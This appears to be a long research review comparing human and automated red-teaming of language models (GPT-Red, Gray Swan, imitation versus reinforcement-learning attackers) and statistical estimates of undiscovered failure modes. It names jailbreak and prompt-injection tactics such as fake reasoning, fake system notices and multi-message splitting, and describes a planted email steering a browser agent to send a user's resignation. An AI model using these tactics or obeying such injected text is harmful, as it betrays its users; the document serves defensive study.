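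The 13% figure has two likely explanations. It could be the share of submitted attacks that succeeded, which was 12.8% across all models, though that number isn't specific to GPT-5.1 and participants could test an attack before submitting it. It could also be the share of a selected set of human attacks that worked when OpenAI reran them on GPT-5.1. Neither would show how many scenarios a large group of people could break. The pooled figure for GPT-5.1 must lie between 35% and 100%, so GPT-Red's lead could be much smaller on that measure, or disappear.

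The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more informative about training. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as people on average. With the same testing tool as GPT-Red, it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. Some of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from repeated access to the target. Wallace and colleagues describe the GPT-5.5 results in words and a chart, without exact scores.

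GPT-5.5 with the tool is a search-based attacker, and GPT-Red is the same model after further training. GPT-Red succeeded more often with the same number of calls to the target. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning improved on search alone, although the number of calls excludes the queries GPT-Red made during training.

In a second test, both models attempted ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, and each ran the whole set three times. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to make progress. In a third test, GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real one. It met all three of its goals, which included canceling another customer's order.

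Wallace and colleagues caution that these results don't show that GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. It has also had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that span several messages, where people did very well in 2024.

### How diverse are GPT-Red's attacks?

The evidence for diversity is much weaker than the evidence for success. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks looked very diverse when they read them, even within one scenario, but they give no diversity score or count of strategies.

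Their most direct evidence comes from an early version trained against nine frozen defenders. They took the attacks that had worked on one defender and tried them on the other eight, and many failed. This shows that the attacker adapted to its target, but not how many strategies it used, because two versions of the same strategy can also fool different models.

The paper also prints eight randomly chosen attacks. At least three of them use fake reasoning. Others pose as a notice from a test system, a set of form fields or a missing step in a software build. So GPT-Red hadn't converged on a single strategy, though it seems to use fake reasoning most often.

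Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks from several earlier training runs. They describe one run as specializing in fake reasoning, another in fake conversations that try to override the system's instructions, and a third in short attacks with odd formatting. These attackers seem to have formed a diverse group of narrow specialists, much like the successive attackers in Active Attacks.

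### Why the results differ

The four studies gave people and machines very different conditions:

| Study | Human side | Machine side | Did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to three people per goal, in conversation | Six methods combined, limited to single messages | People |
| Mulla and colleagues | One user per challenge, by hand | One user per challenge, with scripts | Users with scripts |
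| Nasr and colleagues | A crowd, or one individual | One search run per scenario | The crowd, and narrowly the best individual |
| Wallace and colleagues | Probably an average over attacks | A trained attacker that could test its attacks | GPT-Red |

Pooling people's attempts can greatly change how they compare with machines. In the Gray Swan competition, people succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 but together broke 35.1% of scenarios. A machine that broke 20% of scenarios would look 40 times better than people if compared with their rate per attempt, but clearly worse if compared with the share of scenarios they broke together. Similarly, people eventually beat every challenge in Nasr and colleagues' competition, although their success rates per submission ranged from about 0% to 43.7%, depending on the model and defense.

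The value of feedback seems to depend on the attacker. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, small models did much worse when they revised their attacks than when they wrote independent ones. But Wallace and colleagues found that a stronger model, given the same number of queries, succeeded more often when it could build on earlier results. The advantage was largest when the model had many queries. Methods such as PAIR may therefore have done poorly in 2024 partly because of the models that ran them.

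GPT-Red also had more chance to specialize than the people in the Gray Swan competition. It trained against OpenAI's own models and then attacked another of them, while the people faced 13 models with made-up names from nine developers. They also had less time to learn GPT-5.1's weaknesses, because it joined only for the second main wave.

Automated attackers have almost certainly improved since 2024, because the models behind them are much more capable and can now test and revise their own attacks. But these studies can't show when machines overtook people, or whether they have overtaken a large group of people.

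### Equal success rates, different failures

Even a fair comparison of success rates wouldn't show whether one attacker could replace another. In the earlier six-strategy example, suppose one attacker uses only E, which works half the time. A second attacker splits its attempts evenly between A, which works 10% of the time, and F, which works 90% of the time. Both have an attack success rate of 50%, but the first finds one failure mode and the second finds two others, so a developer who kept only the first attacker would never see F.

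The same problem arises when a study counts scenarios. If one attacker breaks a of n scenarios and another breaks b, the number they both break can be anywhere from a + b − n (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, the best individual broke about 22 of 29 scenarios and the search broke 20. They had between about 13 and 20 in common, so together they broke between about 22 and 29. The search may have added nothing to what this person found, or it may have broken every scenario the person missed.

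As a crowd, people broke every scenario, so the search couldn't break any that they had missed. It could still have broken some scenarios with different strategies.

None of the four studies reports how many strategies people and machines had in common, but some contain indirect evidence about overlap. In the Crucible data, nine of the about 16 users who automated their work on a challenge called deeptweak solved it, while none of the roughly 17 who worked by hand did. On another challenge, seven users succeeded by hand, and the two or so who automated failed. The first result suggests that scripts can find failures that manual testing tends to miss, but the second involves too few automated users to mean much.

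Li and colleagues' study shows that automated methods can complement each other. On 43 biology questions that a model had supposedly unlearned, people beat the best single method by 39.6 percentage points but beat all six methods combined by only 25.6. The other five methods must therefore have added 14 points, or about six questions, to what the best one found.

The most interesting evidence on GPT-Red comes from Wallace and colleagues, who reran the competition's human attacks on GPT-5.6, a model that had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. None of them worked, though the grader recorded one success by mistake. This suggests that GPT-Red's attacks covered the weaknesses those people had used. But GPT-5.6 may have become more robust for other reasons, and people who could adapt their attacks to the new model might still break it. It would also be useful to run the reverse test by training a model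 only on the human attacks and measuring how often GPT-Red breaks it.

### Has anyone compared all three kinds at equal budget?

None of these four studies includes an imitation-trained attacker, so their results don't show how imitation compares with reinforcement learning and search. The closest comparison is in Wizwand's *LLM Red-teaming on Target Victim Model*, an online table of results that seem to come from *Stable-GFlowNet*. The table includes a fine-tuned attacker, several attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and the search-based method Rainbow Teaming, all tested on the same target.

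The fine-tuned attacker almost never succeeded. Rainbow Teaming found more clusters of successful attacks than standard reinforcement learning but fewer than Stable-GFlowNet. The table omits how many queries each method used for training or search and whose attacks the fine-tuned model imitated, so it is weak evidence about attackers that imitate skilled people.

An equal budget is also hard to define, because the methods make their queries at different stages. Suppose an RL-trained attacker makes 18,000 queries to the target during training and then ten for each goal, while a search makes 800 for each goal. For ten goals, the trained attacker makes 18,100 queries in total and the search makes 8,000. For 100 goals, the totals are 19,000 and 80,000. The trained attacker makes fewer queries in total once there are at least 23 goals. An imitation-trained attacker might need no queries to the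 target during training, but it learns from attacks that people had to make first, and their attempts arguably belong in its budget too.

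## Does imitating people limit which failures can be found?

The claim that training an attacker to imitate people limits which failures it can find rests mostly on an argument. The argument is that such an attacker samples attacks roughly as people do, so it will miss failures that appear only under attacks people rarely or never try, or at least take a very long time to find them.

Good evidence shows that people overlook some failures. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* notes that human red teamers often miss unnatural but very effective inputs that automated attacks with access to the target's weights can find. The students in Rome used some inputs of this kind, but they copied them from earlier automated methods. Other gaps are specific to one group of people. The crowdworkers of 2022 never tried role-play, but plenty of others did, so a larger or later record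 would have filled that gap.

Automated attackers also miss some failures. The same study lists techniques discovered by people that don't arise naturally in automated pipelines, such as spreading an attack over several messages, putting a request in the past tense, and splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces. Once discovered, these techniques worked on many models.

The other premise, that an imitator samples as people do, is strictly true only of a perfect imitator with unmodified sampling. Real attackers depart from the human distribution in several ways. Whether this helps them find a failure depends on why they would otherwise have missed it.

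### Four reasons for missing a failure

An attacker has a hard limit when it gives some attack a probability of exactly zero. A language model doesn't do this by itself, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also point out in *The Invisible Leash*. Hard limits come from a sampling rule that cuts off unlikely tokens, or from a test that allows only single messages and so excludes every attack that needs a conversation. The tester can remove these limits without changing the attacker's training data.

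A limit is practical when the probability of finding a failure is above zero but too small for the budget. Strategy F from the earlier example needs about 33,000 attempts, which a machine can make. But suppose an imitator gives each of the 20 tokens in a gradient-found string a probability of one in 10,000. The whole string then has a probability of 10^−80, which is too small for any feasible budget. Many other strings might also work, but it would take an astronomical number of them to make a difference. A claim that imitators "can't" find something is therefore hard to assess unless it gives a probability or a number of attempts.

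An attacker is limited by capability when it tries the right strategy but carries it out badly. For example, an imitator might pose convincingly as a biologist but get the biology wrong. In such cases, using a better attacker would help much more than making more attempts.

Finally, an attack may work without the judge counting it as a success, as happened with some of Padmakumar and colleagues' detectors. This problem affects every kind of attacker, but it could be worse for imitators because a judge trained on human labels may share the blind spots of the people who wrote the attacks.

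A tester who has an example of a missed attack can often work out which limit applies. The tester can detect a hard or practical limit by checking the probability the attacker assigns to the text. If the attacker fails even when told which strategy to use, it probably lacks the skill. If a second judge finds successes among the attacks recorded as failures, the first judge caused the miss.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

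*Capability-Based Scaling Trends* offers the most systematic evidence on the capability limit. The researchers fine-tuned 22 models to remove their safety training and used them to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. They ran four attack methods, including PAIR and TAP, that steer the attacker toward strategies human red teamers use. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals.

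Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, succeeded more often. Against any one target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, the gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)].

The typical relationship across targets was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 · δ − 0.79,

with the attack success rate as a share of goals. To forecast how people will fare, the researchers assigned a human red teamer an exam score of 0.898. Putting that into the formula gives:

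| Target's exam score | Predicted attack success rate (share of goals) |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 11% |
| 0.98 | 2% |

I wouldn't take the exact percentages very seriously, because an exam score is a crude way to represent a person who keeps learning and reuses whatever worked last time. Four early Llama models were also far more robust than expected from their scores, so safety training can matter as much as general ability. An attacker trained specifically to attack models might do better than expected from its exam score.

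Stronger models got better results from the same human-like methods, so an attacker that uses those methods can still improve with a better model. But a better model alone doesn't make the attacker try strategies that people rarely use.

### Generalizing, recombining and drawing on pretraining

A trained model can go beyond its examples, for instance by applying a strategy to goals it has never seen. Padmakumar and colleagues found a modest gain of this kind. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) found a larger one in *Jailbreak-Zero*, where they fine-tuned an attacker on its own attempts in nine categories of harm, teaching it to prefer the attempts that had worked. Its success rate rose two- to fourfold, both in those categories and in new ones. With more than 3,000 training examples per category, performance on the new categories declined, apparently because the attacker had overfitted. However,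 the attacker could have generalized to new topics using strategies it already had.

An imitator can also recombine tactics. The 27 strategies in the second Gray Swan competition can form 351 pairs and 17,550 sets of four, and an imitator may write combinations that nobody has tried. But an imitator left to itself will rarely combine uncommon tactics. Participants switched languages in 0.6% of attempts and appealed to emotions in 0.4%, so an imitator that chose the two independently at those rates would combine them about once in 42,000 attempts. Systems such as WildTeaming avoid this problem because the tester decides how often to draw each tactic.

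Research on reasoning suggests that models need practice at combining skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models that trained on pairs of linked problems also improved on chains of three. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them. If the same is true of attacker models, records of human attacks are fairly good training data, since the average competition attempt used about four strategies at once.

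Pretraining gives the attacker a much larger source of ideas than the attack record. The pretraining text covers fraud, persuasion and computer security, and probably includes many papers on jailbreaks, so it may contain strategies that are missing from the record. This is a strong reason to doubt that an imitator is limited to what its red teamers knew, but a weaker reason to doubt that it is limited to what people in general have thought of, because people wrote most of the pretraining text too.

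### Can an imitator outperform the people it imitates?

In chess, a model trained only to imitate people can play better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on online games, leaving out all players above a certain rating. The models learned only to predict the next characters of a game record, with no reward for winning. When sampled with almost no randomness, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outplay the people it learned from.

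If k experts contribute equally, a perfect imitator learns their average,

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ f_i(y | x),

where f_i(y | x) is the probability that expert i plays move y in position x. The imitator's expected reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which can't be higher than the best expert's. Lowering the sampling temperature changes this, because the model increasingly picks whichever move is most common, as in a majority vote. Suppose 40 of 100 players find the best move in some position, and the other 60 spread themselves evenly over a dozen worse ones. A faithful imitator plays the best move 40% of the time. At a very low temperature, it plays it every time.

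The vote helps only if the experts make different mistakes and the best option is the most popular. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed because its players' moves were less varied. Their theory also assumes that all experts face the same range of situations and that the model's training covers every situation where it will be used.

Red teaming does not meet the most important of these conditions. Most human attempts fail, and the most popular strategy is often not the best, as in the Gray Swan competition. In the six-strategy example, an imitator sampled at a very low temperature would use strategy A every time. The share of its attacks that succeed would fall from 18.7% to 10%, and it would find only one failure mode. A red team also wants many different attacks, whereas a chess player needs only one good move per position.

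The effect could still help within one strategy, where voting might remove individual attackers' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also prove that an imitator can beat every expert when each expert is good in one area and guesses in the others. An attacker trained on a biologist's and a programmer's attacks could use the biologist's approach for biology and the programmer's for code. It would outperform either person alone, but the two working together could have found everything it found. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence of "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

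### Does reinforcement learning add strategies or reweight them?

Many attackers go through reinforcement learning after imitation, which might let them find failures that imitation alone would miss. In theory, the best attacker under the usual KL-penalized objective only changes the probabilities of text the starting model could already write. Researchers have long disputed whether training reasoning models does more than this in practice.

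Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' performance on mathematics, coding and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at k = 128.

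An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Solves problem 1 | Solves problem 2 | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

The original models could have reached some correct answers by lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read their reasoning on some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems that an original model had answered correctly, it had produced at least one valid solution. The original models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

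The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project that trained a small model for much longer, with measures to keep it exploring. Its developers argued that the pattern holds mainly in areas where the original model was already well trained. Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's models with at least 1,024 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. The first version stayed ahead of the original on three kinds of puzzle, even at the largest number of attempts tested.

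Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, the imitation objective, using the same starting model and dataset. Fine-tuning kept or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On one benchmark, reinforcement learning scored higher with a single attempt (40.8% versus 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% versus 55.2%). Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger model. Imitation can therefore widen what a model does, up to the limit of what its teachers know, which may include a lot that the model would rarely have tried by itself.

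### When can training reach something new?

Work from late 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved on to when reinforcement learning adds something. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic problems with scrambled symbols, working either forward or backward. They then used reinforcement learning on harder problems. Models that had learned only one method leveled off at about 60% (forward) and 50% (backward). A model that had learned both reached at least 95%, because it discovered which method suited which problem. No new method appeared in any of the runs. For an attacker, this would mean that reinforcement learning chooses from the strategies the attacker has already learned by imitation.

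Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, argue that the limit comes from the reward. They trained versions of one model on a single competition problem, either rewarding only the right answer or also giving partial credit for five intermediate steps. The table shows how often each version solved it:

| Starting model | Before training | Reward for the answer only | Partial credit |
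|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuned on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| First trained to avoid the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit greatly helped the unmodified model, which pieced together solutions that differed from the one the researchers had supplied to the fine-tuned version. But the unmodified model already solved the problem about once in 26 attempts, and the version that started at zero learned some of the steps but still never solved it. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Clay and colleagues' conclusion that a good enough reward can teach behavior the starting model practically never shows.

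Other results fit this weaker reading. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were slightly too hard for the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a problem the model never solves provides no success to reinforce. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the reward covers only the final outcome, getting well beyond the starting model can take exponentially many queries in the worst case.

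### What this means for attackers

Attackers have the same problem when a target is very robust. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that PISmith, with a 4-billion-parameter attacker, had a 0% attack success rate on the AgentDyn benchmark after training directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra. The paper reports significantly better results with a curriculum that treats the target's robustness as the difficulty of the task.

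Attackers in red teaming can often get partial credit, for example from judges that rate responses on a scale. This should help an attacker improve an attack that nearly works, but it won't help with a strategy like F until the attacker tries something close enough to F to earn any credit.

The losses from reinforcement learning are probably worse for attackers than the reasoning studies suggest. Pass@k counts problems solved, so a model that loses one of its two ways of solving a problem gets the same score. An attacker that loses one of its two ways of making a model fail no longer finds that failure mode. Testers can also usually make many attempts, and the less-trained models did best when given many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which collects practical lessons from such training, reports that accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points while the share of problems solved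 within 64 attempts fell by about three. It therefore seems worth running the imitation-trained version of an attacker alongside the RL-trained one.

### Have attackers found strategies that people missed?

The most direct claim comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), which reports that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning used strategies against the company's browser agent that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in external reports. The attacker could test each injection in a simulator before submitting it. In the report's one worked example, a planted email makes the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

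This is evidence that a machine can find strategies outside a particular human record, which an imitator of that record would struggle to do according to the ceiling argument. But OpenAI doesn't list or count the new strategies, or explain how it matched them against the human ones. If the human campaign was small, it would have missed many strategies that other people know. The attacker's advantage may also have come partly from access to the target's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outside users. OpenAI also doesn't report whether the attacker missed strategies that the human team found.

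Wallace and colleagues similarly describe GPT-Red's fake chain-of-thought attack as "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it. Some participants in the second Gray Swan competition also used attacks of this kind, so people can evidently find them too.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, seem to offer a cleaner test. Their system starts with four attacks based on human work, and a language model then proposes and programs additional ones. Against Llama-3.1-70B, they compared three versions:

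| Attacks available | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human only | 75% |
| Machine-proposed only | 78% |
| Both | 82% (86% in the paper's text) |

The language model gets its proposals by searching recent research papers and rating how new and promising each method looks, so this result doesn't show that machines match people at inventing attacks. Several of the eight attacks it added came from published work, including the past-tense attack, which people had discovered. The attacks most likely to be its own inventions use logic puzzles and obscure cultural references, but the comparison doesn't separate those from the rest. The gap between 75% and 78% is also small, about seven goals if this test used the same 240 goals as the main experiment.

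Jailbreak-Zero gives its attacker no human strategies. For each harmful goal, a general-purpose model writes 1,000 attacks from a simple instruction. The system tries them on two small open models and sends the 30 most effective to the real target. At least one of the 30 worked for 99.5% of goals against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models by now. So a developer doesn't need a collection of human attacks to get a high success rate. But the attacker had learned from human text in pretraining. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues didn't compare its attacks with human ones, and their diversity score counts topics.

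The four projects used very different standards of novelty:

| Project | Compared its attacks with | Method of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas attacker | OpenAI's human campaign and external reports | Not published |
| GPT-Red | Attacks known at the time | Not published |
| AutoRedTeamer | Its own library of attacks | A language model's rating of each paper |
| Jailbreak-Zero | Its own other attacks | Word overlap and number of topics |

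Damianakis and Psounis similarly complain that leading systems rely on inspection to judge diversity or use unpublished lists of strategies, so nobody can compare their coverage. Nasr and colleagues also relied on inspection, and noticed no completely new strategy in the attacks their search produced.

A better test would adapt PIPETTE's strategy dictionary, which He and colleagues build from the attacker's own discoveries. If they built it from a large record of people's attacks instead, a low explainability score would mean that an attack differs from what those people tried. Human readers could then check the successful attacks with the lowest scores.

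For now, strings found by gradient search are the clearest example of failures that people miss and that an imitator of human prose would almost never produce. For attacks in ordinary language, credible reports describe strategies that were missing from particular human records, but none of these projects shows that an attacker found a strategy skilled people couldn't have found with more time.

### The case for imitating people

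A developer may care most about the failures that people are likely to cause, in which case missing F hardly matters in the six-strategy example. An imitator finds failures roughly in order of how often people would cause them, which is a sensible order for fixing them. It can also reproduce tactics people have discovered that other automated attackers tend to miss, such as spreading an attack over several messages.

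Making an attacker imitate ordinary users can reduce both how often it succeeds and the range of failures it finds. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues steered their attacker toward realistic text by mixing in the predictions of a model trained on real chatbot prompts. With a 20% weight on that model, the average attack success rate fell from 21.1% to 12.6%, and the number of topics covered by successful attacks fell from 196 to 176. Those prompts came from ordinary users, so imitating skilled red teamers might lead to smaller drops.

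The attacks people write will also change. Anyone can use an open model to write attacks, and *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* warns that better open models put existing systems at greater risk. An imitator trained on last year's human attacks is a poor guide to what adversaries will do with a model's help.

A tester can split the budget between approaches. If an attacker followed the human mix in 90% of its attempts and divided the other 10% evenly among all six strategies, it would need about 200 attempts, instead of 33,000, for a 95% chance of succeeding with F. This works only if F is on the tester's list. If nobody has recorded F, the tester has to spend part of the budget on methods that aren't limited to the list, such as gradient search or an attacker rewarded for successes that no known strategy explains.

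## How can the number of undiscovered failure modes be estimated?

A tester who spends part of the budget on unlisted strategies also needs to know whether many failure modes remain undiscovered. Ecologists face the same problem when they catch insects in a rain forest, sort them by species, and want to know how many species they missed. In red teaming, successful attacks correspond to the insects and failure modes to the species. The ecologists' methods rely mainly on the rarest finds, because if many species in a survey were caught only once, the survey probably missed others.

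### The chance that the next success is new

Suppose n successful attacks fall into S failure modes. Write f1 for the number of modes found exactly once and f2 for the number found exactly twice. The missing mass, which is the probability that the next success belongs to a mode not yet seen, is then about

f1 / n.

Alan Turing devised this estimate while breaking the Enigma codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It works because f1 of the n successes have a failure mode that no other success shares. If the successes came in random order, the last one was equally likely to be any of them, so the probability that its mode was new was f1/n.

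The same argument in symbols uses p_i, the probability that a success belongs to mode i. After n successes, mode i is still missing with probability (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected missing mass is

Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^n.

Mode i turns up exactly once with probability n · p_i · (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding this up over all modes and dividing by n gives

E[f1] / n = Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^(n−1),

which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 successes instead of n. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but the difference is negligible for large n. The formula needs no assumption about how many modes exist or how common each one is. It does assume that the successes are independent and that the probabilities stay fixed.

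Suppose 1,000 successes fall into 40 modes, with 12 modes found once and 6 found twice. The missing mass is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%, so the tester can expect to need about 83 more successes to find a new mode. If 18.7% of attempts succeed, as in the six-strategy example, that takes about 450 more attempts. The typical error of the 1.2% estimate is about 0.49 percentage points, according to a formula in Skorski (2021), *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a genetic algorithm to search for a better estimator for each sample. The estimators they found had about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error, which would reduce the typical error here only to about 0.44 points.

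The missing mass is specific to the attacker that produced the successes. An attacker that has collapsed onto one strategy might produce 1,000 successes in a single mode. Then f1 is zero, and so is the estimated missing mass. This estimate is correct for that attacker, because its next success will almost certainly be in the same mode, but it means that mode collapse gives the most reassuring estimate possible. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applies these methods to software testing, likewise warns that the estimates hold only for inputs that the testing tool can generate.

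### How many modes are missing?

In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao proposed a way to estimate the number of missing species. The version now known as Chao1 puts the total number of modes at

S + f1² / (2 · f2).

In the example, this gives 40 + 144/12 = 52, so about 12 modes are undiscovered. If no mode has appeared exactly twice, the second term becomes f1 · (f1 − 1)/2.

Chao meant this as a lower bound. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) explains that the missing mass is never zero and could contain any number of extra species if each is rare enough. A missing mass of 1.2% could consist of 12 modes with probability 0.1% each, or 1,200 modes with probability 0.001% each.

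The bound itself follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With f0 for the number of missing modes, the expected counts are

E[f0] = Σ (1 − p_i)^n,

E[f1] = n · Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^(n−1),

E[f2] = ½ · n · (n − 1) · Σ p_i² · (1 − p_i)^(n−2).

By the inequality, the square of the sum in E[f1] is at most the product of the sums in E[f0] and E[f2]. Rearranging gives

E[f0] ≥ ((n − 1)/n) · E[f1]² / (2 · E[f2]),

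which is Chao1's extra term apart from a factor very close to one. The two sides are equal when all modes are equally likely. Common modes contribute almost nothing to these sums, so in practice it is enough for the rare modes to be about equally likely. The more the rare modes differ, the further the true number can lie above the estimate.

Two invented targets show how far. From either one, a tester should expect roughly the counts in the example:

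| | Even target | Uneven target |
|---|---|---|
| Common modes | 19 | 15 |
| Rare modes | 33, with a probability of 0.1% each | 22, with a probability of 0.2% each |
| Extremely rare modes | None | 600, with a probability of 0.001% each |
| Modes found in 1,000 successes | 40 | 40 |
| Modes found once, and twice | 12, and 6 | 12, and 6 |
| Missing mass | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Total number of modes | 52 | 637 |
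| New modes in the next 1,000 successes | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| New modes in the next 10,000 successes | 12 | About 60 |

Chao1 gives an estimate of 52 modes for both targets. That is right for the even target but 585 too low for the uneven one, and the tester can't tell from the counts which target they have. However, the missing mass is the same for both targets, and the number of new modes in the next 1,000 successes is nearly the same. A tester can therefore trust a short-range forecast much more than an estimated total. Böhme cites ecologists' rule of thumb that such forecasts should go no further than double the sample size.

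A single rare mode can also go completely undetected. In the six-strategy example, a set of 1,000 human successes has a 62% chance of not containing F. In that case, strategies A to E would each appear dozens of times, so f1 and the estimated missing mass would both be zero, and Chao1 would estimate a total of five strategies. The missing-mass estimate would be nearly right for human attackers but far too low for an adversary who favors F.

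### Comparing two attackers

A tester with two attackers can estimate the total number of failure modes from the overlap between the failures each one finds. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they mark the fish they catch, release them, and check what share of a later catch has marks.

Suppose attacker X finds 30 modes and attacker Y finds 24, with 18 in common. X has then found 18 of Y's 24 modes, or 75%. If Y's modes are a fair sample of all modes, X has found about 75% of all modes too, so the total is

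30 · 24 / 18 = 40.

Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 modes, which leaves an estimated 4 unseen. This estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 16 modes in common instead of 18, the estimated total would be 45, with 7 unseen.

The calculation only works if a mode that X finds is no more likely than any other to be one that Y finds. Two imitators trained on the same human attacks are a clear case where this fails. Suppose a target has 60 modes, and 30 of them respond to human-style attacks. The imitators find 80% and 60% of those 30, independently of each other, and none of the rest. On average they find 24 and 18 modes, with 14.4 in common, and the estimate is

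24 · 18 / 14.4 = 30.

The imitators have together found 27.6 modes, so the tester would report 92% coverage, but the true figure is 46%. The method correctly estimates the number of human-style modes but misses the other half of the target's modes. Adding more imitators of the same kind would only make the tester more confident in the wrong total.

In general, if X finds mode i with probability a_i and Y finds it with probability b_i, the estimate is roughly

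(Σ a_i) · (Σ b_i) / Σ (a_i · b_i).

This estimate equals the true total when a_i and b_i are uncorrelated across modes, and is too low when they are positively correlated. Shared training data can cause a positive correlation, but unrelated attackers can have one too, because some modes are easier to find. Suppose 20 of the 60 modes are easy and 40 are hard, and each attacker independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 22 modes and they have 16.6 in common, which gives an estimate of about 29.

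Attackers that specialize in different modes produce the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose the better of the two imitators, which finds 24 modes, works alongside a gradient search that finds 18 of the other 30 modes and only 2 of the human-style ones. They would have about 1.6 modes in common, and the estimate would be 24 · 20 / 1.6 = 300, five times the true total. Although its estimate is useless, this pair is the better one to run because it finds about 42 modes, compared with 28 for the two imitators.

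### What happened when software testers tried this

Most of the practical experience comes from fuzzing, the automatic testing of a program with huge numbers of generated inputs. In Böhme's framework, each input is a specimen, and its species can be, for example, the path it takes through the program's code. The framework also helps when testing has found no bugs, because any input that triggers a bug would then belong to an unseen species. The missing mass is therefore an upper bound on the probability that the next input triggers a bug.

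Böhme's main example is a week-long test of a library that reads JPEG images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths found twice | 70 | 42 |
| Missing mass | 0.0007% | 0.00008% |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

Böhme suggests that a tester who saw these figures would carry on after 12 hours and probably stop after 24. That seems sensible, but the estimated totals behind the percentages were less accurate than they look. The fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the 24-hour estimate of about 5,200 was certainly too low. The 12-hour estimate of about 6,370 was probably too high.

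Böhme also ran ten 100-hour tests on each of six programs. For four programs, the estimated total came within 10% of its own 100-hour value in the first 12 hours, and for the other two this took 48 hours. However, the error was bound to shrink as the tests approached 100 hours, because the estimate was being compared with its own later value. The results for libxml2, a library for reading XML files, are more convincing. After 100 hours, the estimator predicted that about a third of the library's paths were still undiscovered. Further testing raised the average number of paths found from 7,656 to 10,846 by 800 hours.

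Liyanage and colleagues gave seven estimators a harder test. On five small programs, where the fuzzer could cover all the reachable code, six of the seven eventually came within 15% of the true total on average. On six real programs, all seven predicted what the researchers call false peaks. For instance, after a day of testing the video software FFmpeg, the fuzzer had covered 15,296 blocks of code, and the estimated totals ranged from 15,362 to 17,237. After a week, the fuzzer had covered 22,555 blocks.

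To test whether the fuzzer's learning caused the false peaks, the researchers simulated new tests by sampling from the frequencies recorded in the week-long tests, which kept the probabilities fixed and made the total known. The estimates still contained almost no information about the total until testing was within about a factor of ten of finding everything. Large numbers of rare species are evidently enough to cause false peaks.

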